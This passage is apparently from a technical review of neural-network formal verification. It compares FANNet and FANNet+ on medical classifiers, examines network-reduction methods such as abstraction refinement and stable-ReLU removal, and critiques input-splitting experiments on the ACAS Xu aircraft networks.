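Naseer and colleagues compared the two frameworks on both medical networks using the same noise bounds. The average times include only seed inputs that withstand the noise, so each run had to complete a proof and could not stop early at a counterexample.

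| Network and noise bound | FANNet | FANNet+ | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, ±1% | 430 s | about 4 s | over 100 times |
| Heart disease, ±2% | 13,770 s | about 4 s | over 3,000 times |
| Heart disease, ±10% | 87,800 s | 15 s | almost 6,000 times |
| Leukaemia, slowest reported case | 2.4 hours | under 1 s | over 8,000 times |

The last row is the source of the headline claim that FANNet+ is up to 8,000 times faster.

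For the heart-disease network, the growth in time is more informative than the ratios. When the noise bound rises from ±1% to ±10%, the number of noise vectors increases 2,401-fold, but FANNet+ takes only about four times as long. This is good evidence that the solver handles many vectors at once. The model has three states at every bound, so the increase in time must come from the formula.

This baseline overstates the advantage of FANNet+, however. At ±10%, a plain loop over all noise vectors probably takes less than a second for one heart-disease sample, so it would still be faster than FANNet+. On the leukaemia network, the loop takes seconds and FANNet+ takes less than one second, so the two are closer. The symbolic method should be clearly faster with larger noise bounds or a larger number of noisy inputs, where the loop becomes impractical, but these timings don't cover those cases.

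Naseer and colleagues don't test symbolic noise alone on much larger networks. They claim that FANNet+ handles networks with about 80 times more parameters, but that figure comes from the aircraft networks, where they also split the input domain. The heart-disease network has only about four times as many parameters as the leukaemia network, and FANNet could already check it, though slowly.

### The heart-disease study

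This network predicts whether a patient's blood vessels are narrowing. Its data set has 261 training samples and 42 test samples. The network's accuracy is 90% on the training samples and 86% on the test samples, which leaves 36 correctly classified test samples as seed inputs. The discrete attributes receive no noise, on the grounds that they are much less likely to be slightly off.

| Noise bound | Seed inputs that some noise misclassifies | Test samples both correct and robust |
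|---|---|---|
| ±2% | 5 of 36 | 31 of 42 (74%) |
| ±5% | 8 of 36 | 28 of 42 (67%) |
| ±8% | 10 of 36 | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| ±10% | 13 of 36 | 23 of 42 (55%) |

The network's noise tolerance is below 1%, so at least one seed input fails at ±1%. The leukaemia network, by contrast, had no failures at ±11% and only 8 out of 32 at ±40%.

This large difference does not show that the leukaemia network is better made, because the same percentage of noise may disturb the heart-disease measurements much more than the genetic ones. The last column of the table is probably the most useful for a clinician, because it also counts the patients whom the network misclassified without any noise. Accuracy falls from 86% to 55% if the classification must also stay correct under 10% noise.

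### Counterexamples as evidence

Naseer and colleagues want many counterexamples for analyzing bias and sensitivity. FANNet+ collects them with the same loop as FANNet, excluding each counterexample it finds and checking again until none remain or five minutes have passed. A faster check helps because the loop repeats it many times, on a formula that grows slightly with each exclusion. Depending on the noise bound, FANNet collected 15 to 117 counterexamples on the heart-disease network within the time limit, and FANNet+ collected 100 to 2,181.

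The finding on bias held with the larger collection. In the leukaemia data, noise often caused the network to misclassify AML samples as ALL but rarely the reverse, even at large noise bounds. About 70% of the training samples are ALL, and Naseer and colleagues suggest that this imbalance caused what they call a strong bias towards ALL. In the heart-disease data, errors occurred in both directions, though more often from "no narrowing" to "narrowing". They call this a moderate bias and note that the two classes were nearly balanced in training, at 55 to 45.

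The explanation is plausible, but comparing two networks provides little evidence for it, since they also differ in size, inputs and accuracy. A better test would be to retrain the leukaemia network on balanced data and see whether the bias disappears. The counterexamples are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. Only eight leukaemia samples fail at ±40%, so even thousands of counterexamples at that bound would come from eight patients.

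The sensitivity finding held up less well. In 2020, Naseer and colleagues used FANNet and found no counterexample with positive noise on i5, one of the five input genes, which suggested that the network was completely insensitive to such noise. The larger collection of counterexamples from FANNet+ includes some with positive noise on i5. Naseer and colleagues now describe i5 as "relatively insensitive" to positive noise, which can still contribute to a misclassification in certain combinations. No input of the heart-disease network showed a similar one-sided pattern.

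This correction matters because the 2020 paper had proposed using such findings to reserve expensive, precise measurements for the sensitive inputs. A laboratory that relied on the first result might have accepted readings of i5 that were too high. The mistake was to conclude that something did not exist because it had not yet been found, an inference that model checking is supposed to replace.

It was also avoidable. Adding the condition η₅ > 0 to the noise bound and running the checker once for each seed input would show whether positive noise on i5 ever occurs in a misclassification. UNSAT for every seed input would prove the claim for those inputs and that bound, and a single SAT result would refute it. Checking whether i5 can change the class by itself is even easier. At ±40% there are only 80 non-zero noise values per gene for each seed input, so testing all five genes on all 32 samples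 takes 12,800 runs of the network.

The collected vectors aren't enough to answer that narrower question, because each one has noise on every input at once. In the toy network, the misclassifying vector (1, 1) includes positive noise on x₀. But the network keeps the class when 1 + a > 3b, so that noise helps to keep it, and the misclassification comes entirely from the noise on x₁.

### Are the counterexamples representative?

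A solver returns whichever counterexample its search reaches first. It isn't guaranteed to sample counterexamples uniformly, so the proportions in the collection may be quite different from those among all misclassifying vectors.

The toy network shows how far off they can be. Let a and b range from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 121 noise vectors. By the inequality above, 62 of them fail the property (ties included). Suppose a solver tries small values of a first and runs out of time after finding 20 counterexamples. All 20 have a ≤ 0.2, so a plot of them would suggest that misclassification occurs only when there is little noise on x₀, but 41 of the 62 failing vectors have a ≥ 0.3.

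Naseer describes the choice of noise vectors in FANNet as non-deterministic, but this does not answer the objection, because in model checking the term means that any permitted value may occur, not that all values are equally likely. The pseudocode uses a function called "rand", but a random starting point would not by itself make the resulting counterexamples a random sample. FANNet's collection also depends on the order of the seed inputs, since vectors found for one are excluded for all later ones.

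The objection does not apply if the loop ends because no counterexamples are left, since the collection is then complete and its proportions are exact for the grid. Finding every counterexample is realistic for the heart-disease network at ±1% noise, which has 81 noise vectors per sample, but not for the leukaemia network at ±40%, which has 81⁵, or about 3.5 billion.

Random sampling is the natural remedy for cases like that. In the later, quantitative part of her dissertation, Naseer uses sampling-based methods, including the statistical framework QuanDA (Quantitative Deep Neural Network Analysis), and aims to give confidence intervals where exact results can't be obtained. The share of m noise vectors, drawn independently from a stated distribution, that cause misclassification estimates the true probability, with a 95% margin of error of at most about 0.98/√m. With 10,000 vectors the margin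 is at most about one percentage point, and testing that many on the leukaemia network takes a fraction of a second. The bias question then becomes whether the probability of misclassification is higher for AML samples than for ALL samples, and by how much.

Such sampling answers the objection about solver-chosen counterexamples, but it doesn't provide a proof, since 10,000 samples without an error only suggest that the error rate is below about 0.03%. The result also depends on the chosen distribution. Naseer criticises some existing quantitative methods for unrealistic assumptions about the distribution of a network's outputs, but a uniform distribution of noise between −40% and 40% would also be an assumption, and probably an unrealistic one for a laboratory instrument. Sampling more noise also doesn't increase the number of patients in the test set.

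## Shrinking the network before checking it

FANNet+ merges output states, but the formula it gives the solver still contains every neuron. In larger networks, those neurons account for most of the solver's work, so several methods build a smaller network and check that instead.

A verdict on the small network is useful only if it carries over to the original. If the reduction is exact, both networks compute the same output, so every verdict carries over. If the reduction over-approximates, the small network's output is always at least as bad as the original's, or is a range that contains it. A proof of safety then carries over, but a counterexample may be spurious, meaning it breaks the rule only in the small network.

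### Merging neurons by their effect on the output

Model checkers often respond to a spurious counterexample by putting detail back where the small model went wrong. Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, describe this loop, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), as a frequent part of model-checking frameworks. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, apply it to ReLU networks with a single output y that must not exceed a limit c. The steps are:

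1. Classify each hidden neuron by whether raising its value raises or lowers y, and by whether its outgoing weights are positive or negative.
2. Merge neurons of the same class within a layer, in such a way that the small network's output y′ is never below y.
3. Check the small network. If y′ never exceeds c, neither does y, and the property holds.
4. Otherwise, run the counterexample through the original network. If y exceeds c there too, the violation is real.
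5. If it does not, the counterexample is spurious. Split a merged neuron and return to step 3.

The restriction to one output is mild, because a few extra neurons can turn many properties into this form. For example, if class 0 is correct, ReLU(L₁ − L₀) + ReLU(L₂ − L₀) is above zero exactly when class 1 or class 2 has a larger output than class 0.

Here is a network small enough to follow by hand, with both inputs between 0 and 1:

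a = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂), y = a + 2b.

Raising a or b raises y, and both have positive outgoing weights, so they belong to the same class. The merged neuron m takes the larger of the two incoming weights from each input, and its outgoing weight is the sum of theirs:

m = ReLU(2x₁ + 3x₂), y′ = 3m.

Since m is at least as large as both a and b, 3m is at least a + 2b. The largest value of y′ is 15, at the input (1, 1), so y ≤ 15.

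The property y ≤ 12 needs two checks. The small network violates it at (1, 1), but the original network outputs only 11 there, so the counterexample is spurious. Splitting m restores a and b, and the second check succeeds because y = 4x₁ + 7x₂ never exceeds 11.

The solver can return a spurious counterexample even when the property is false. For example, y ≤ 10 is false because y reaches 11, but the solver might return (1, 0.5), where y′ is 10.5 and y is 7.5. The loop would then have to refine the network before it found the real violation.

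### Why the neurons need classes

If the output were y = a − b instead, merging a and b in the same way would give an outgoing weight of 1 − 1 = 0, and y′ would always be 0. But y is 1 at the input (1, 0), so the small network would no longer bound the original. Raising b now lowers y, so b belongs to a different class from a. Merging neurons that lower y with each other uses the smaller incoming weights instead of the larger ones.

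Many neurons in a real network fit no class, because they push the output up along one path and down along another. Elboher and colleagues replace such a neuron with copies that have the same incoming weights and divide the outgoing ones among them, so that each copy pushes the output in only one direction. This step doesn't change what the network computes, but it can make the network up to four times larger. Merging as far as possible afterwards leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer.

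The main test case was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. The copying step can increase the number of hidden neurons from 300 to 1,200, and full merging then leaves at most 24.

Elboher and colleagues state that y′ is never below y for any input, but this is guaranteed only if the values entering the layer are non-negative, because a larger weight on a negative value lowers the sum. ReLU outputs are always non-negative, but the network's own inputs may be negative, particularly after normalisation. At the input (−1, 1), the example network has a = 0, b = 2 and y = 4, but m = 1 and y′ = 3.

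One repair is to measure each input from its lowest permitted value and adjust the biases to compensate. The merged neuron then takes the larger bias. For inputs between −1 and 1, this gives m = ReLU(2u₁ + 3u₂ − 3), with u₁ = x₁ + 1 and u₂ = x₂ + 1. At the same input, y′ is now 9, which is above 4. Another repair is to leave the first hidden layer unmerged.

### Choosing what to split

With only two neurons, refinement had to restore the whole original network, but in a larger network it matters which neuron is split off. Elboher and colleagues compare each original neuron with the merged neuron that replaced it. They multiply the difference in an incoming weight by the difference in the neurons' values on the spurious counterexample, and split off the neuron with the largest product.

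In their example, three neurons have incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3), and the merged neuron has (4, −1). On the counterexample (1, 0), the three neurons have values 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron has value 4. The largest products are 3 × 3 = 9 for the first neuron, 0 for the second and 2 × 2 = 4 for the third. The first neuron therefore becomes separate again, and the other two stay merged.

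A single split may not remove the counterexample, but each split brings y′ closer to y or leaves it unchanged. After finitely many splits, the network computes the same output as the original, so the loop terminates if the underlying verifier does and is complete if the verifier is.

Elboher and colleagues found that starting with the smallest possible network, made by merging neurons as far as possible, was almost always faster than a more careful start, which merged the most similar neurons first and stopped when the property failed on some sample inputs. They had expected the smallest network to be a wasteful starting point, since it might need many refinements. It was presumably faster because each check of a very small network takes so little time.

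They then compared the verifier Marabou with and without abstraction, allowing 20 hours per query. The first set of queries covered two properties on each of the 45 networks. They used the second set to check whether the preferred advice could change for inputs within 0.1 of a chosen point.

| | 90 property queries | 900 robustness queries |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
| Solved with abstraction | 58 | 805 |
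| Median solving time, Marabou alone | 63,671 s (17.7 hours) | 15.07 s |
| Median solving time, with abstraction | 1,045 s (17 minutes) | 0.026 s |
| Average final size (original: 310 nodes) | 385 nodes | 104 nodes |

Abstraction helped on the hard queries but failed to solve 88 of the easier ones. The medians don't reflect these failures, because they include only queries that both versions solved. They also count only the time that Marabou spent solving, not the time spent copying, merging and splitting neurons. That extra time hardly matters next to 17 minutes, but it could easily exceed 0.026 seconds. For robustness queries like these, it would make sense to run Marabou alone for a minute or two and try abstraction only if that fails.

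For the property queries, the final "small" networks were surprisingly larger on average than the originals, yet easier to check, so the number of neurons is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Elboher and colleagues suggest that these networks were easier to check because many of the original neurons remained merged.

### Weights that are intervals

*Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) merges any neurons within a hidden layer, regardless of class, and gives the merged neuron a range of possible weights. For each input, the smaller network then produces a range of outputs that contains the original network's output.

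The range for a merged neuron's outgoing weight must run from the smallest to the largest of the original weights, with both multiplied by the number of neurons merged into that neuron. The multiplication is needed because one contribution replaces several. Suppose that an input of 1 goes to two neurons with weight 1, and each passes its value on with weight 1. The output is 2, but a single merged neuron with weights of 1 would output only 1.

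In the earlier example, the merged neuron has incoming weights between 1 and 2 for x₁ and between 1 and 3 for x₂. Its outgoing weight is between 2 × 1 = 2 and 2 × 2 = 4. At the input (1, 1), the merged value can be anything from 2 to 5, so the output can be anything from 4 to 20. The true output is 11. This method proves y ≤ 20 but not y ≤ 15, which merging by class proved immediately. Unlike merging by class, it also gives a lower bound and doesn't enlarge the network first.

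To find the output range, Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal translate the interval network into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their translation multiplies values directly by the lowest and highest weights, so inputs that can be negative need the same shift as before. They tested one ACAS Xu network in detail, with 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 merged nodes and 30 random groupings for each number. The optimiser Gurobi finished on the reduced networks but not on the unreduced one. Its running time on the reduced networks rose steeply with the number of nodes and made up most of the total time.

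The bounds became tighter with more nodes, but they also depended heavily on the grouping. With two merged nodes, the upper bound varied by a factor of two between random groupings. The experiment measured output ranges but included no attempt to prove the standard ACAS Xu properties, so it does not show whether the ranges are tight enough to be useful.

*Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) reports that INNAbstract, a more recent interval method, can reduce an ACAS Xu network to ten neurons, but the resulting output sets have a radius of up to 10¹⁷. A proof on such a network would be valid, but the output sets are too large to prove any useful property.

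### Neurons that always agree

Merging neurons that always have the same value does not change the network's output. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) uses this idea to extend bisimulation from states to neurons. Two neurons in a layer can merge if they have the same activation function, bias, and total incoming weight from each group of merged neurons in the previous layer.

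Suppose neurons p and q always have equal values. One neuron in the next layer receives p + 3q and another receives 2p + 2q. Their incoming weights differ but add up to 4 in both cases, so both neurons receive 4p and can also merge. Their outgoing weights don't have to match, because the merged neuron uses the sum of those weights.

To find the smallest such network, Prabhakar's algorithm first groups all neurons in each layer that have the same activation function and bias, then splits the groups until the neurons in each one have matching totals. The reduced network gives exactly the same output as the original for every input, so proofs and counterexamples both carry over. But training rarely produces neurons that match exactly, and Prabhakar acknowledges that exact bisimulation allows only limited reduction. The paper proves the method correct and reports no experiments.

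Approximate bisimulation allows the biases and totals to differ by up to δ. The small network's output may then differ from the original's, but only by a bounded amount. If the bound is 1, a proof that the small network never exceeds 10 shows that the original never exceeds 11. If the small network produces a value above 12 for some input, the original exceeds 11 for that input.

There may no longer be a single best grouping. With δ = 0.2, a neuron whose total is 1.0 can merge with one at 0.8 or one at 1.2, but not with both.

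The larger problem is how fast the error bound grows. For a network with k layers after the input, it is

b · ((2a)ᵏ − 1) / (2a − 1),

where a, for ReLUs, is the number of neurons in the widest layer times the largest absolute weight. The factor b is proportional to δ, and at least as large. (The published theorem has 2/a in place of the first 2a, but its proof multiplies the error by 2a at each layer.) A network shaped like ACAS Xu has seven layers after the input and up to 50 neurons in each. Even if no weight exceeded 0.5, a would be 25 and the bound would be about 16 billion times b. With δ at one millionth, the guaranteed error would still be at least 16,000. The actual error would probably be far smaller, but a proof can only use the bound.

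### Removing ReLUs that cannot switch

All the reductions so far rely on neurons that are similar across the network's whole input space, or at least its non-negative part. But a verifier usually has to cover only a small region 𝒳, where many ReLUs are stable, meaning they never switch between active and inactive. All three ReLUs in the toy network were stable for noise between 0 and 1.

*Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) removes stable ReLUs automatically. Deciding exactly which ReLUs are stable is NP-hard, so the method computes quick bounds on each neuron's input instead. These bounds may miss some stable neurons, which leaves more neurons in the network but keeps the reduction correct.

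Neurons that are always inactive output zero and can be removed. Neurons that are always active output a linear function of the previous layer, so their combined contribution to each neuron in the next layer is also linear. One new neuron for each neuron in the next layer can compute that contribution instead.

In an example from the paper, a layer has five ReLUs and feeds two outputs, with both inputs between −1 and 1. One ReLU is always inactive, three are always active and one can switch. The three active ones together contribute x₁ − x₂ + 1 to the first output and 3x₁ + x₂ + 7 to the second, so two new neurons replace them. The inactive ReLU is removed, which leaves three ReLUs instead of five. The first sum can fall to −1, which a ReLU would change to 0, so the new neuron computes x₁ − x₂ + 2 and the first output subtracts the extra 1.

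Zhong and colleagues work backwards from the output layer, because it usually has few neurons and so allows the layer before it to shrink a lot. In real arithmetic, the reduced network matches the original exactly for every input in 𝒳, so a verdict of "safe" or "violated" on the reduced network also holds for the original. Outside 𝒳, a stable neuron might switch, and the reduced network would then be wrong. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that rounding errors in the reduction are a further risk.

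They tested twelve image classifiers with the verifier α,β-CROWN, which had won the annual competition in 2021 and 2022. Four of them show the range of results:

| Classifier | ReLUs before | ReLUs after (average) | Time to reduce | Verification before | Verification after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 1,536 | 992 | 0.14 s | 100.5 s | 89.8 s |
| Digits, large convolutional | 48,064 | 3,251 | 0.32 s | 43.3 s | 26.2 s |
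| Small photographs, 10 classes | 14,436 | 7,607 | 0.64 s | 39.3 s | 30.8 s |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 286,820 | 7,207 | 3.50 s | 14.3 s | 5.7 s |

The twelve networks became 10.6 times smaller on average, but verification became only 1.52 times faster. With a limit of 300 seconds, α,β-CROWN proved 346 of the 359 properties after the reduction, up from 335 without it. The times for the combined system presumably include the reduction time. If they don't, the speed-up for the largest network falls from 2.5 to about 1.6.

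A modest speed-up is to be expected, because the reduction keeps every ReLU that can switch, and those are the ones that make verification hard. The verifier still has roughly the same cases to work through, but each takes less arithmetic.

Zhong and colleagues also tested two other verifiers, with larger overall gains. VeriNet proved 102 properties instead of 81, an increase of 25.9%. But 18 of the 21 additional properties came from two networks that VeriNet could not read in their original form. The reduction turns complicated architectures into a plain sequence of layers, and for VeriNet this conversion mattered more than the smaller size. On the six networks it could already read, VeriNet proved only three more properties (84 instead of 81), though it ran 1.65 times faster on average.

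PRIMA, an incomplete verifier that runs on a CPU, proved 98 properties on the reduced networks, up from 61 on the originals. On the two 100-class networks, it timed out on every property before the reduction and proved 21 of 48 afterward. Its running time grows with about the cube of the number of neurons in a layer, so it can benefit more from a smaller network than α,β-CROWN can.

### Merging neurons with similar values

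A more aggressive reduction merges neurons that can vary a little within 𝒳, as long as their values stay close to each other. DeepAbstract (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) groups neurons that behave alike on a data set. This finds many candidates for merging, but neurons that agree on every example in the data set may still disagree on other inputs. Ladner and Althoff report that DeepAbstract achieves large reductions only without formal guarantees. When it has to provide error bounds, 80–90% of the neurons remain.

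Their own method starts from bounds on the neurons' values over 𝒳. It collects neurons whose whole range lies within a tolerance δ of some common value, removes them, and adds the range of their combined contribution to the next layer's biases. Suppose three neurons have values in [0.98, 1], [0.97, 0.99] and [0.99, 1], and feed the next neuron with weights 2, −1 and 3. Their total contribution is between 3.94 and 4.03, so all three can be replaced by adding this interval, of width 0.09, to the next neuron's bias.

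The small network is an over-approximation because it allows every combination of values within the ranges, including some that the original cannot produce. If the small network is proved safe for inputs in 𝒳, so is the original, but an apparent violation may be spurious. Ladner and Althoff then keep more neurons and try again until they succeed or return to the original network. They choose only the share of neurons to keep, and a binary search finds the tolerance that produces it. Unlike CEGAR, the loop does not use the counterexample to decide which neurons to restore.

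They measured the trade-off on two digit classifiers, each with six layers of 200 neurons. One used ReLUs and the other used the sigmoid function, a smooth curve that levels off at 0 and 1. Each pixel could vary by 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. "Verified" is the share of images provable on the original network that were still provable after the reduction.

| Tolerance δ | Sigmoid: neurons left | Sigmoid: verified | ReLU: neurons left | ReLU: verified |
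|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | 69% | 55% | 76% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 42% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 64% | 100% | 56% | 100% |

The tolerance greatly affects the size of the reduced sigmoid network but hardly changes that of the ReLU network, because most of the neurons removed from the ReLU network are always inactive. Removing those neurons introduces no error, and the method of Zhong and colleagues would remove them too, so allowing approximation shrank this ReLU network hardly any further.

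Image inputs can also be grouped, because neighbouring pixels often have nearly the same colour. Ladner and Althoff sorted all 3,072 input values of one truck photograph into 21 groups. For a convolutional digit classifier with sigmoid activations, they reduced the 784 inputs to 28 on average, and the total time fell from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds. Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022) had already applied abstraction refinement to convolutional networks in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, so the novelty of Ladner and Althoff's method seems to lie in its use of similar pixels. They nonetheless describe it as the first network reduction, to their knowledge, to consider convolutional networks explicitly.

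The gain was smaller on ACAS Xu, where the inputs are not pixels. For one property, the reduced network kept 61% of the neurons, and the average time fell from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds, including the reduction. This test divided 𝒳 into parts but needed only one reduction, because a reduced network that is valid for all of 𝒳 is valid for every part of it. Reducing the network separately for each part would take more computation, though it would probably remove more neurons, since more ReLUs are stable in a smaller region.

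### Do current verifiers still benefit?

The best evidence that reduction helps a leading verifier is the 1.52-fold speed-up of α,β-CROWN from 2023. Elboher and colleagues used an early version of Marabou, and Ladner and Althoff measured running times with their own set-based verifier. None of these experiments shows how much reduction would speed up a current version of a leading verifier.

Removing stable ReLUs is the safest choice, since it took at most a few seconds in these tests and cannot cause false alarms in exact arithmetic. It should help most with large networks and small input regions, or with a verifier that cannot read the original architecture. A tool that already treats stable ReLUs as linear has less to gain. The over-approximate methods could in principle save more time because they can also remove ReLUs that switch, but refinement may use up the time saved.

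More recent work addresses whether a user can trust the result. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) combines abstraction with proof production, in which a verifier supports an UNSAT answer with a proof that a separate program can check.

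## Splitting the input domain

A verifier can divide the set of inputs and check each part separately instead of shrinking the network. In a smaller region, fewer ReLUs can switch between active and inactive, and the bounds on their values are tighter. In FANNet+, Naseer and colleagues propose coarse-grain verification and random input segmentation for checking safety properties. Verifiers designed to produce proofs use exhaustive splitting, in which the parts together cover the whole domain.

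| Procedure | What one check covers | What follows if every check passes |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse-grain verification | One point | No violation at the grid points |
| Random input segmentation | One line segment | No violation on the chosen segments |
| Exhaustive splitting | A box, with every point in it | No violation in the domain |

### A grid of points

Coarse-grain verification samples each input at a chosen step size and checks every combination of the resulting values. Naseer and colleagues recommend it for properties that fail on a large part of the domain, but acknowledge that it can miss rare violations.

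The example network keeps the same classification as long as 1 + a > 3b, where a and b are the noise on its two inputs and each ranges from 0 to 0.4. The property fails in a triangle with corners (0, ⅓), (0, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.4), which takes up 1/24 of the input square. A grid with a step of 0.2 detects the violation because it includes the point (0, 0.4), but a finer grid with a step of 0.15 misses it because it stops at 0.3.

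### Lines through random points

Random input segmentation replaces the points with lines. The published algorithm works as follows:

1. Cut the range of each input into a chosen number of equal bins.
2. Leave one input free to take any value in its full range.
3. Choose one bin for each of the other inputs, and fix each input at a random point in its bin.
4. Ask the model checker whether any value of the free input violates the property. If so, stop and report the counterexample.
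5. Otherwise, repeat steps 3 and 4 for every combination of bins, and then repeat everything with each of the other inputs as the free one.

The number of checks follows from the bins. For property P1 of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, Naseer and colleagues cut the five input ranges into 3, 4, 4, 2 and 2 bins. With the first input free, there are 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 64 combinations of bins for the others. Adding up the five choices of free input gives

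64 + 48 + 48 + 96 + 96 = 352 checks per network.

The checks don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel. Naseer and colleagues also allow for more than one free input, though the printed algorithm has only one.

Each check covers a line segment in a five-dimensional box. Any number of segments would leave almost all of the box unexplored, so the method can find violations but cannot prove safety. Suppose a property fails in a region that spans a tenth of each input's range. A segment passes through this region only if all four fixed inputs fall within the region's ranges, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000 on average. With 352 segments, the chance of finding the violation is at most about 3.5%.

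That is ten times the chance of finding it with 352 random points, because all five of a point's inputs have to be right. But each segment requires a call to the model checker, whereas a point can be tested with one run of the network. About 3,500 random points would give the same chance as the 352 segments, and an ordinary computer can test that many in well under a second.

### The example network again

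For the example network with both noises between 0 and 0.4, the chance of a miss can be worked out exactly. With one bin per input, there are only two checks:

- With a free and b fixed at random, the check succeeds if b is at least ⅓, which has a probability of 1/6.
- With b free and a fixed at random, it succeeds if a is at most 0.2, which has a probability of 1/2.

Both checks fail with a probability of 5/6 × 1/2 = 5/12, so the method misses the violation about 42% of the time.

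With two bins per input, the method always finds the violation, because one of the four checks fixes a at a value between 0 and 0.2 and leaves b free. For any such a, setting b = 0.4 changes the class or produces a tie.

This success depends on the triangle being exactly as wide as a bin. If both noises range only up to 0.36, the property fails only where a is at most 0.08. The useful bin for a now runs from 0 to 0.18, so the check with b free succeeds with probability 4/9. The check with a free and b in its upper bin succeeds with probability 4/27. Both checks miss the violation 47% of the time, even with two bins per input. More bins would help, but a user who doesn't know the size of the violation can't know how many are enough.

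### "Sound" and "optimal"

Naseer and colleagues call the method sound, meaning that its counterexamples are real. It is also sound in the standard sense, but only because it never returns "safe" (UNSAT). If all its checks pass, it returns "no counterexample found".

The paper also gives a condition under which the method is "optimal". With I inputs, of which M are free and M′ are fixed, and n "noise options", the condition is

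Iⁿ > Mⁿ · I! / (M! M′!).

For five inputs with one free, this becomes 5ⁿ > 5, which is true whenever n is at least 2. The method therefore meets the condition in practically every case, but the condition omits the number of bins, which determines the number of checks. Suppose each of the five inputs can take four values and has three bins. Testing everything takes 4⁵ = 1,024 runs of the network. Random segmentation makes 5 × 3⁴ = 405 checks of four values each, or 1,620 runs in total. It takes more runs than exhaustive testing and covers less, yet it counts as optimal under the condition.

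The condition can also fail when segmentation reduces the work. With four free inputs, seven values per input and one bin, exhaustive testing takes 7⁵ = 16,807 runs and random segmentation covers 5 × 7⁴ = 12,005 cases. The condition fails because 5⁷ = 78,125 is less than 4⁷ × 5 = 81,920. The base and the exponent are probably the wrong way round, since I inputs with n values each have nᴵ combinations, not Iⁿ. Swapping them fixes this case but not the first. The condition concerns only the amount of work, not the chance of finding a violation.

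### The ACAS Xu experiment

Each ACAS Xu network receives the distance to another aircraft (the intruder), the angle at which the intruder appears, the intruder's heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn and strong right turn. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. The numbers in a network's name show when it is used. The first stands for the previous advisory and the second for the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude band.

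*Reluplex* (2017), the paper that introduced the verifier of the same name, defined ten properties for these networks. Naseer and colleagues used the first four, on all 45 networks:

- **P1:** if the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500.
- **P2:** in the same situation, "clear of conflict" does not have the highest score, so it is never the worst option.
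- **P3:** if the intruder is straight ahead, close, and approaching, "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.
- **P4:** the same holds if the intruder is straight ahead, close, and moving away more slowly than the aircraft behind it.

They first tried coarse-grain verification, which took a few seconds per network and found no violations. They explain this by saying that the properties don't fail on large parts of the domain. The step sizes suggest a simpler explanation, that the search checked very few points. For P1 and P2, the distance step is 10,000 feet, but the properties cover a range of less than 5,000 feet. The steps for both speeds are also larger than their ranges. Only the two angles take more than one value, with a step of 1 radian over a full circle, so a grid that starts at the lower limits has 7 × 7 = 49 points. For P4 it has just two, since only the angle to the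 intruder takes more than one value. A search this small gives almost no evidence of how common violations are.

(The printed step for P3 is 10⁻⁹ for every input. That grid would have about 8 × 10⁴⁹ points, which no computer could test in a few seconds. If the minus sign is a misprint, the grid had a single point.)

Naseer and colleagues then used random input segmentation with a timeout of two hours and compared the results with those of Reluplex and its successor Marabou. If any one of the checks timed out, they counted the whole property as a timeout for that network. The totals for the 45 networks are:

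| Property | Reluplex | Marabou | FANNet+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 21 proved, 24 timeouts | 28 proved, 17 timeouts | 45 timeouts |
| P2 | 40 violated, 2 proved, 3 timeouts | 34 violated, 1 proved, 10 timeouts | 34 violated, 11 timeouts |
| P3 | 3 violated, 42 proved | 3 violated, 42 proved | 3 violated, 2 with no counterexample found, 40 timeouts |
| P4 | 3 violated, 42 proved | 3 violated, 42 proved | 4 violated, 31 with no counterexample found, 10 timeouts |

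FANNet+ had its best result on P2, where it found as many violations as Marabou, including three on networks where Marabou timed out. But it timed out on six networks where Reluplex found a violation. This contradicts the claim in the paper's appendix that FANNet+ finds a counterexample whenever either of the other tools does, though the main text makes an exception for timeouts.

The violations are not alarming. *Reluplex* reports that P2 fails on 35 of the 36 networks it was meant for, and that this later turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. The original definitions of P3 and P4 exclude the three networks that violate them, 1_7, 1_8 and 1_9. These networks are used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft have at least a minute before they lose vertical separation, so "clear of conflict"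 may well be reasonable there.

The timeouts, which left FANNet+ without a result in 106 of the 180 cases, are harder to excuse. If the experiment followed the printed algorithm, each check varied only one input and so covered a line, along which a ReLU network's outputs are piecewise linear. A short program could follow the line from one ReLU switch to the next and check the ends of each piece. This should take seconds for all 352 lines, unless they cross an unusually large number of pieces. The difficulty seems to come from encoding the whole network as a formula for nuXmv, not from the question itself. Naseer and colleagues say they made the comparison to test whether the verdicts agree, not to compare speed.

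### Network 2_2

The verdicts disagree in one case, network 2_2 on P4. FANNet+ reports a violation, while Reluplex and Marabou both report that none exists. Naseer and colleagues conclude that FANNet+ is right and say they confirmed the counterexample with Marabou's Python interface.

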